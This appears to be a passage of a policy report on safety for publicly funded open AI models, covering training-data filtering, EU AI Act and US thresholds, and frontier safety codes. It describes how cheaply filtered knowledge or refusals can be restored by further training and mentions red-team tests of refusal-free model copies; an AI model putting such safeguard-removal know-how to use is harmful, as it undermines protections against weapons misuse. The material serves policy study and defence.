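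Scores on the general tests barely reflect the loss of the medical documents, because few of the questions concern infectious disease. In a later experiment that gives a better idea of the damage, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. The largest model's performance on biology questions fell about a third as much as its performance on medical questions, while other subjects were almost unaffected. Removing a subject also weakens a model's knowledge of closely related subjects, including knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

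*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can also suppress any information that someone in power dislikes. A government would only need to change the list of filtered words to remove mentions of a massacre or an opposition party. If it filtered a public dataset, developers who trained on that data without knowing what was missing would reproduce the gap in their own models.

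A fully open builder can partly answer this by publishing its filter, so that outsiders can check what it looks for. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, but withheld the documents they had removed and redacted parts of their instructions to the language models. This was sensible, because a collection of the removed documents is what someone would need to teach the subject back to the model. A builder who filters out dangerous material therefore cannot be completely open about its training data.

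### Medicine and viral proteins

Most of the follow-up work on language models uses medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they hid only the medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each page, that fraction fell to about one seven-thousandth. This method also did less damage to performance on biology for the same effect on medicine.

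Removing only words, rather than whole documents, also made the model easier to safety-tune. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without the whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, whereas the model trained without only the words learned to tell the two apart. This would matter to the Apertus team, whose models already refuse too much.

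The encouraging trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a search result. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights, and the larger Apertus model already has 70 billion.

Their results on durability were weaker than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Undoing the removal of words took 13 times as much medical text as undoing unlearning, but undoing the removal of whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much.

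Glarou and Jaggi, of EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus, found that filtering whole documents was weaker still. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 words and word pieces of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require facts.

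Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million words and word pieces to catch up, some 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general ability hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by training their models on false biology, but it did not help and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Glarou and Jaggi's method looks more promising, but 2.1 million is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

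The most critical follow-up comes partly from the UK AI Security Institute itself. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences and help biologists design new proteins. When they removed all viral proteins from the training data, the largest models became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

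Most viral sequences are public, so an attacker could collect them without the difficulty that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data may be necessary. A university could help control access to the data, but it could not control access to the model while letting everyone download the weights.

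*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes instead that the builder train on everything, steer the dangerous knowledge into a particular set of weights, and delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues see an advantage in getting two models from one training run, because the builder could keep the complete version for trusted researchers. A public builder could publish the reduced version and let biologists use the complete one on its own servers.

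### Who has adopted it

EleutherAI has released the models from its experiment. The model card, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists 18 of them, all intended for research. Several companies also report filtering their training data for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but EleutherAI found that none described their methods or how much data they had removed. The lead researcher wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he had seen little on the subject from developers of open models.

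The clearest adopters of data filtering work in biology. The team that built the genome model Evo 2, led by the non-profit Arc Institute, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues report that another team later trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

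No public builder appears to have filtered a general-purpose language model in this way for everyday use. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, it answered 67% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly. Other open models of its size scored about the same, so OLMo 2 7B shows no sign of such a filter.

The Apertus team put its precautions into the training data first because refusals are easy to remove. However, its filters for opt-outs, personal data and toxic text were not meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The toxicity filter comes closest to a safeguard against misuse, but it targets the kind of behaviour that filtering seems least able to prevent.

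Adding a filter for dangerous knowledge to Apertus would not be simple. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English and suspect that translation exercises confused it, while the Apertus training data covers more than a thousand languages. As with requests to delete personal data, a new filter also does little for a version built on old weights, so the universities would have to train a model from scratch to get the full benefit.

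The Apertus team might reasonably decide that filtering is not yet worthwhile, because EPFL's own tests found that Apertus 1.5 gave no useful help with home-made weapons even without its refusals. But those tests left out biological weapons, where the evidence for filtering is strongest, and a more capable successor may not be as harmless. The best time to add a filter is when the team next trains a model from scratch.

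Filtering may also harm public builders less than companies that want to sell one model for every purpose. O'Brien quotes Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why models for the public sector need to learn everything. The Canton of Ticino can translate its documents with a model trained without virology texts. A hospital would need virology more, but it could put the relevant papers in the prompt, where a filtered model can use them almost as well as an unfiltered one.

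## What the law asks of public builders

For a model of Apertus's size, the European Union's AI Act mostly requires paperwork, above all a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It does not require the Swiss universities to filter virology papers out of that data or to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety duties apply only to the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Apertus 1.5 took about three quarters of that number.

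Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The American rules have a higher threshold and do not yet apply to any of the public builders discussed so far.

### Whom the Act covers

Regulators measure training in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission offers a simple formula for most language models:

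training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of words and word pieces

The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Swiss AI trained the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, with 8 billion weights, on 19 trillion words and word pieces, which took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Teuken 0.6, with 7 billion weights and 6 trillion words and word pieces, took about 2.5 × 10^23. Both are well above the threshold, while the models in EleutherAI's filtering experiment, at about 2 × 10^22 each, are well below it.

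The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate of training compute, which multiplies the number of processors by the training time, each processor's top speed and the share of that speed it reached. BLOOM trained on 384 processors for about three and a half months. At the speed and usage the Commission assumes for the same family of chip, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so even a model from 2022 is large enough to count.

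The Act sets other conditions besides size. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it defines placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A university could argue that giving away weights is not a commercial activity. This argument would be plausible for a model built to test a theory, but less so for Apertus, which the universities promote to companies and public offices. They do not seem to rely on it, since they have filled in the EU's form for the training data and given a date on which they placed Apertus 1.5 on the EU market.

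When the Commission set the 10^23 threshold, it dropped several smaller models that its draft had used as examples. It did so because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it did not consider such models typical of what the Act should cover.

The duties fall on the "provider", which can be a public authority or a company. In a consortium, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the provider may sometimes be the consortium itself. BLOOM's licensor is a group of volunteers with no legal entity. Hugging Face led the project, so it would be the obvious candidate for provider. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain a model to make up for something they can no longer change, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

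People who adapt a model rarely become providers. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, they do so only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the larger Apertus 1.0 model, that would mean training it on about another 5 trillion words and word pieces. Neither a hospital that fine-tunes Apertus on its own letters nor someone who removes its refusals will ever come close to that amount.

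### What an open-source release excuses

| Duty | If the release qualifies as open source |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Excused |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Excused |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, for builders based elsewhere | Excused |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Still required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Still required |

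To qualify, a builder must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence, and let people obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the same conditions. Article 53, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still requires open-source builders to cooperate with the authorities.

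The Commission reasons that a company that wants to build on an open model can already examine it, so a duty to document it would add little. But weights reveal hardly anything about the text a model learned from, or whether the builder had the right to use it. The exemption therefore leaves the two duties concerning training data in place, even for a fully open builder that publishes the data.

The copyright policy has to cover opt-outs. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must identify and respect such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. The Apertus team identified the websites that were blocking at least one of the common AI crawlers in January 2025, then removed them from all its earlier collections too, going back to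 2013. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the team used the same list for version 1.5. That version may therefore have been trained on pages whose owners opted out after January 2025, depending on where the team got the text.

### Would a restrictive licence lose the exemption?

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best available test for public builders' licences and policies.

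A research-only licence does not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's first example of a disqualifying term is a limit to non-commercial or research use. Teuken 0.6, under CC BY-NC 4.0, would therefore not be exempt if it falls under the Act at all, and its German builders would have to prepare both sets of documentation. They would not need a representative because they are in the EU. Teuken 0.4, under Apache 2.0, is unaffected. Offering a model free to academics while charging companies also disqualifies it, because the Commission treats this as a way of making money from the model.

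Use restrictions like BLOOM's are harder to judge. In one paragraph of the guidelines, the Commission wants licences to allow use with no restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on the same or comparable terms. In a later paragraph, it permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and must not unfairly target particular groups of users. The later paragraph would make no sense if the earlier one had no exceptions, so some use restrictions must be acceptable.

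BLOOM's ban on exploiting children would surely count as proportionate. But the Commission could reasonably find the bans on medical advice and on generating information for asylum cases disproportionate, since both also cover helpful uses. The Commission does not explain whether a builder would lose the whole exemption over one disproportionate clause. Paragraph 7, in which BigScience reserves the right to restrict a user remotely, is hard to reconcile with the requirement that providers not use their intellectual property to limit use.

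StarCoder's narrower list of use restrictions has a better chance of passing. If it passed, StarCoder would be open source under the AI Act but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition. The flow-down clause should not be a problem, because the Commission accepts terms that require anyone who redistributes a model to do so under comparable conditions.

The guidelines do not mention indemnities like the one in the first Apertus policy, but the indemnity is probably compatible with them, because the Commission's examples of charging all involve a regular price or paid service rather than a risk of having to pay. The universities could also point out that the model is free to obtain, that the licence itself is Apache 2.0, and that the Commission allows open-source licences to contain various other terms. The argument against the indemnity is that the Commission defines access as the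 right to obtain a model "without any payment requirements or other restrictions", and a promise to cover someone else's legal costs is a kind of payment requirement, even if most users will never have to pay.

The download gate may be a bigger problem. If people have to provide personal data to get a model, the Commission treats this like charging for it, unless the builder uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. It does allow user verification as a reasonable safety measure. The Apertus team collects usernames and email addresses for version 1.5 to record that users have accepted its terms and to tell them about updates. Updates that correct security faults would fit the exception, but those that remove a person's data on request serve privacy, and the record of who accepted the terms serves the universities' legal position. Apertus 1.5 would therefore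 not qualify for the exemption under a strict reading of the guidelines, even though the universities earn nothing from the gate.

Losing the exemption would have modest consequences. The Apertus team already publishes most of what the documentation duties require. But the universities would need a representative in the EU, whom they should have appointed before the release, and the Swiss National AI Institute names none in its data summary. The rule also discourages other builders from gating their models, because the exemption is safest for those that ask nothing of users before a download. Yet a gate is one of the few ways to learn who has downloaded a model and to warn them about a fault.

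### Where the exemption ends

A builder gets no exemption for openness if its model is classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. This class covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

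The provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse. The three excused duties also apply.

The exemption exists because publishing weights makes a model easier to inspect, which can replace some paperwork, but publishing them does not make the model less dangerous. The Commission may ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the provider of an open model can take down only its own copy.

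A builder must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. It should therefore estimate the total before the main training run starts. With the notification, it can use evidence such as test results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The builder has to prove this, and the safety duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, even though the builder has begun to reduce it.

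This could be a realistic option for a university. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading companies improve their models, but the threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until the Commission changes it. An academic model could pass the threshold several years after the leading companies' models did and still be far less capable than their current ones.

### How far Apertus is from the line

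| Model | How the figure is calculated | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion words and word pieces | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | Fuller estimate by Hernández-Cano and colleagues | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Fuller estimate scaled up to 17 trillion | About 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Systemic-risk line | Reached by a 70B model at about 22 trillion | 10^25 |

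The simple formula gives a slightly lower total for version 1.0 than the builders' own estimate because it leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the words of a passage to one another. Under this formula, a 70B model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion words and word pieces instead of 22 trillion.

The figure for version 1.5 assumes that its additional training used as much computation per word as the original training. It probably used a little more, since the new version can take in passages four times as long. The estimate also leaves out safety tuning and other later stages. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% in the estimate. A real total 30% above 7.6 × 10^24 would be about 9.9 × 10^24, still just under the threshold.

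The Apertus team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, and the Commission counts all such training by the same provider towards a single model. The total compute therefore grows with every update, though it would restart at zero if the team trained a new model from scratch. For version 1.5, the team trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion words and word pieces, and it plans to release new weights at least twice a year. If every update were as large, the third from now would take Apertus past 10^25 FLOP, possibly as early as the beginning of 2028.

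When adding up its computation, a builder can leave out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of other models whose answers it copied. It must count the computation used to generate artificial training text, including text it discarded, unless it makes that text public. This exception gives fully open builders a small legal advantage.

The threshold is a crude measure of danger. A small model that learned from a much stronger one can be more capable than its FLOP total suggests, and a large model trained on ordinary web text in a thousand languages may be less capable. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy but uses it because builders can calculate it fairly easily in advance.

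### Grading the data summaries

The duty to publish a training-data summary is the easiest for outsiders to check. Providers use a Commission form to name their main datasets and crawlers and explain how they handled opt-outs and illegal content. In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute reports training on 17 trillion words and word pieces, none of them bought from rights holders or taken from users' conversations.

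Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these forms. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third at Mozilla, which funded the project. They break the form into 242 questions and weight each from 1 to 25 by importance, according to the lab's *Methodology*. The lab acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement. Each form gets a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether people can find and understand it so that, for example, an author could tell whether a company had copied their website.

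In January 2026, the lab gave Swiss AI's form for Apertus 1.0 an A for transparency (92.9%) and an A+ for usefulness (97.1%), the best results up to then. Only four providers had published a form by March, all of them for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

Version 1.5 did much worse at first. The AI Accountability Lab's August evaluation, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave it a C (54.2%) and a C+ (61.0%). The difference came almost entirely from one question, which asked whether the universities had used crawlers. They ticked "yes" but gave no details, so they scored close to zero on that section, which had not applied to version 1.0. Most of the other sections received the same scores as before.

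The lab was right to object, because a website owner needs a crawler's name to block it. But the low grades are weak evidence of how open Apertus is overall, since the same form links to the datasets and the code used to prepare them. By December, the lab had raised version 1.5's grades to B+ and A+. The lab invites providers to report corrections, so the universities may have supplied the missing details.

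The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the latest grades. These are some of them:

| Model | Builder | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM-France, the group behind Lucie | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss universities | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss universities | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM-12B | Poland's digital ministry | B+ | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
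| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Public builders get good grades, but probably more because of their openness than their public funding, since the best grades went to Pleias, a small French company. A builder that publishes its datasets can copy their names into the form. The large companies risk more by disclosing this information, because rights holders could use it against them in court. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) objects that no provider named the websites it crawled, even though the form asks for them.

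By December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that it thought should have one. All 46 come from companies, but the list is preliminary, so it does not prove that every public builder has complied. Olmo 3 and the final version of EuroLLM-22B, which both came out after the duty began, are in neither group. The grades also measure only how well a builder fills in a form, so a model with an A+ data summary can still give a teenager dangerous advice.

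### Enforcement and the Code of Practice

All these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is more than GPT-NL's entire public budget of €13.5 million, though a public builder that made an honest mistake would be unlikely to face the maximum. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the Commission's AI Office is already investigating how well providers have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

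In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) describes the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The delay helps a canton or hospital that builds a high-risk system on Apertus, but it gives the universities no extra time for the model itself.

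A builder that also runs a chatbot has further duties as the provider of an AI system. The Act requires such providers to mark generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them as artificial. Some services already online before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Public AI opened its Apertus 1.5 chat service on 24 July, so the later date may have applied to it. BigScience had tried something similar in BLOOM's licence, which required every user to label generated text. The EU places the duty to mark text mainly on the system's supplier, who is much easier to find.

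Providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last is meant for models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises its commitments. If a provider signs, the Commission will mostly check whether it keeps to the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign has to explain how it complies by other means, perhaps by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions.

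Signing the Code does not guarantee that a provider will avoid enforcement. Only official technical standards would create a legal presumption that it complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Swiss National AI Institute has not signed, but it has published a document on how Apertus relates to the Code. Smaller builders may also adopt the safety chapter voluntarily. A university whose model is below 10^25 FLOP could do so to show funders that it takes safety seriously.

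### The American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's and about thirteen times the estimated training compute of Apertus 1.5. A 70B model would have to be trained on more than 220 trillion words and word pieces to reach it.

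Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

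SB 53 does not exempt universities or non-profits, but they hardly need an exemption while their models are so far below the threshold. If one of them crossed the threshold, the revenue test could produce odd results. A non-profit like Ai2 would probably owe only the lighter duties, while a rich private university with a hospital might owe the heavier ones because its total revenue exceeded $500 million, even if its AI laboratory earned nothing. The law also includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably at the University of California, so the state may one day help a public builder train larger models.

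Ai2 is the American builder most likely to come near any of these lines, because its new training software can handle models approaching a trillion weights. If it trained a model that large, it would owe the EU's safety duties long before California's. A model that used all its weights for every word would pass the EU's line after training on fewer than 2 trillion words and word pieces, and California's after about 17 trillion. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so training them takes considerably less computation per word. With 50 billion weights in use, the model would pass the EU's line at about 33 trillion words and word pieces.

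New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. New York's legislators had paid more attention to universities than California's had. The version they passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. That wording would not exempt Ai2, which is not a university, and it leaves unclear whether a university is still doing research when it releases a finished model to the public.

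The federal government has relied on promises from companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that applies to those who agreed to it, whatever the size of their models, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the six is a public builder, and the accord does not oblige universities or research non-profits to do the same.

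## Whether public builders can and should meet frontier safety standards

According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. No public builder discussed so far is among them. A university could still follow the chapter voluntarily, and a government funding a model could require its builder to do so. Some of the duties would be easy for such a builder to meet, but others are written for developers that can keep their weights private.

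### What the standard requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every company signing the chapter must assess:

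- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down

For each risk, the company defines levels of capability and states in advance what safeguards each level would require. At least one level must be higher than any its model has reached.

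Before release, the company tests what the model can do. Its testers must be at least as good at getting the model to do dangerous work as the people who might misuse it, so if a criminal could train the model further, the testers should do the same. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most of these tests and using testers with a doctorate, published research or three years' experience in the field. Qualified outsiders must test the model too. The safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and further training, and the company must protect the weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them.

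After release, the company watches for serious incidents and reports them to the EU's AI Office. It has two days to report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If it cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, it must hold the model back or withdraw it.

Leading companies also have their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a procedure for judging whether a model could help with dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company applied it to its open-weight gpt-oss models, which makes this the most useful precedent for a public builder. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that OpenAI promised this testing and then delayed the release, citing safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report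 2026*, OpenAI trained copies to be as harmful as it could make them and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. It released the models in August 2025.

### How the public cases measure up

| Duty | Record of public builders | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Apertus 1.5 in part; Olmo 3 through multiple-choice questions; no published tests for BLOOM or EuroLLM | Specialist staff |
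| Bring in outside evaluators | Apertus 1.5 | Finding qualified people |
| Use safeguards that survive attack | None | Open weights |
| Protect the weights | The duty ends on release | Matters only for a model held back |
| Watch for incidents | Apertus 1.5 has contact details for people who download it | Staff, and private copies nobody can see |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Apertus 1.5 had a review that could block release | Impossible after release |

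The Apertus team came closest to running the Code's capability tests. It tested whether copies of the model that don't refuse requests could help with weapons, hacking and influence campaigns. But it left out biological and nuclear weapons, described no experiments with training on dangerous material, and reported no tests for loss of control. The last omission is the easiest to defend because Apertus 1.5 is a poor agent. Xu and colleagues did not design its later training for long tasks that involve other programs, and the model cannot combine written reasoning with using them.

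The Apertus project had enough computing time to run fuller tests. Its allocation for version 1.5 was 9 million processor-hours, of which the main training runs used about 2 million. The whole allocation would be worth roughly $18 million at the rate of about $2 per processor-hour that Ai2 used to price Olmo 3's training. Retraining one of EleutherAI's filtered models on the subject removed from its training data costs about $50. Apertus 70B has about ten times as many weights, so the same experiment should cost hundreds of dollars.

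The expensive part of these tests is hiring people who can collect the dangerous text lawfully and recognise whether an answer about a nerve agent would actually work. Apertus had a core team of 17 for version 1.0, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, and 23 for version 1.5, along with about 90 other contributors. Even a project of that size turned to a government laboratory for expertise on chemical weapons. A smaller builder such as the EuroLLM consortium would have to do the same or leave the tests out.

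Open release makes it easier to give outside evaluators access. The Code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and forbids retaliation against those who publish their findings. Builders of open models provide this access automatically by publishing the weights, which the Code lists as one way to comply. The Apertus team also publishes the versions of its models from before preference training, which refuse far less. But anything evaluators discover after the release comes too late to prevent it.

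The duty to use robust safeguards conflicts most with open weights. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model and hold up against further training, which refusals do not. Filtering the training data lasts longer, but only for some kinds of knowledge. Most of the other safeguards the Code lists, such as screening questions and answers or limiting access to vetted users, require the company to run the model itself. Xu and colleagues rely mainly on Apertus not being very capable. This is a reasonable answer under the Code, because a model that poses an acceptable risk without safeguards does not need them. A builder whose model became dangerous would have very few options besides keeping the weights private.

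It would then have to protect them. The Code exempts any model weaker than at least one already available for download, so Apertus has no such duty now. But it was trained on Alps, a supercomputer that the team shares with many unrelated scientific projects. Sharing the machine is good for science, but it probably makes it harder to keep a secret from a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that companies lack the classified information about threats that governments have. A university that decided to withhold a model might therefore need the state's help to do it safely.

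Incident reporting mostly needs staff. The Code suggests watching public forums and software repositories, reading police and media reports, and giving people a form to fill in. A few employees could manage all of this. The Apertus team could also ask companies that host the model, five of which it has already compared for speed, to pass on complaints. But the reporting deadlines start only when a builder learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a builder that never hears how private copies are used could meet every deadline and know almost nothing about misuse. Casper and colleagues list getting better information about the real-world uses of open models as one of the field's unsolved technical problems.

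Builders need resolve more than money to hold back a dangerous model. Apertus's manual review could have blocked the release, but the team has not published the criteria it used. The Code expects builders to set their thresholds beforehand and justify them. It also recommends that whoever monitors the risks should not run the research that creates them. The universities could do both for almost no money, and they could publish the thresholds without revealing any test questions.

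Builders of open models cannot effectively follow the Code's instruction to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but they can compensate by being stricter before release. The Code already requires a safety margin in case testers missed something or the model becomes more capable after the assessment. Builders of open models should make that margin wider.

### How far public models trail the frontier

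The case for exempting public builders depends heavily on how capable their models are. Companies' open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at six months to a year in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year.

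Public models are much further behind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models for which companies publish only the weights. Their results give a rough idea of the gap. On a test of how well models use other programs, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 70.1%, compared with 71.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released 19 months earlier. On a test of finding and combining information in about 128,000 words and word pieces of text, Apertus 70B scored 65.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has about an eighth as many weights, scored 94.1%.

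These are only two tests, and public models differ. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B scored 73.8% on the first, better than Apertus or Llama. Still, Apertus seems to be about a year and a half behind companies' open models, and it must be further behind the frontier.

A lag of this size makes it unlikely that Apertus gives criminals anything new today, but it does not keep public models below any fixed level of danger. If the best public models stay about two years behind, a university could release one as capable as today's strongest models by late 2028. Whether that would be safe depends on what today's strongest models can do and how well society has prepared by then.

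### The case for the same duties

Some people would hold everyone who releases weights to the standard expected of frontier companies, because a release cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports much of this argument. It says developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, using both the methods established for closed models and additional tests for what people could do by modifying them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important.

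Özcan and colleagues warn the EU against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. In their example from 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile updated its open R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks and which anyone could download with minimal constraints. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests. They add that a lack of catastrophes so far is poor evidence of safety when models are improving quickly.

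This argument is convincing for models of similar ability, but it is a much weaker reason to treat all models alike, because being unable to recall a model matters little if the model cannot help anyone do serious harm. By mid-2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, and even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times larger than others. Requiring 20 days of expert testing for each would mainly take experts away from examining the dangerous ones.

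It is difficult to know that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. People may find better ways to use it after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools, and the builder cannot then withdraw it. Every public builder therefore has good reason to run at least a cheap set of capability tests, and to investigate further if the results are surprising. Even the EuroLLM consortium could add a basic check for little money. Özcan and colleagues think open access may remain appropriate for most systems, and reserve tighter controls for frontier models that exceed defined thresholds.

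### Duties in proportion to added risk

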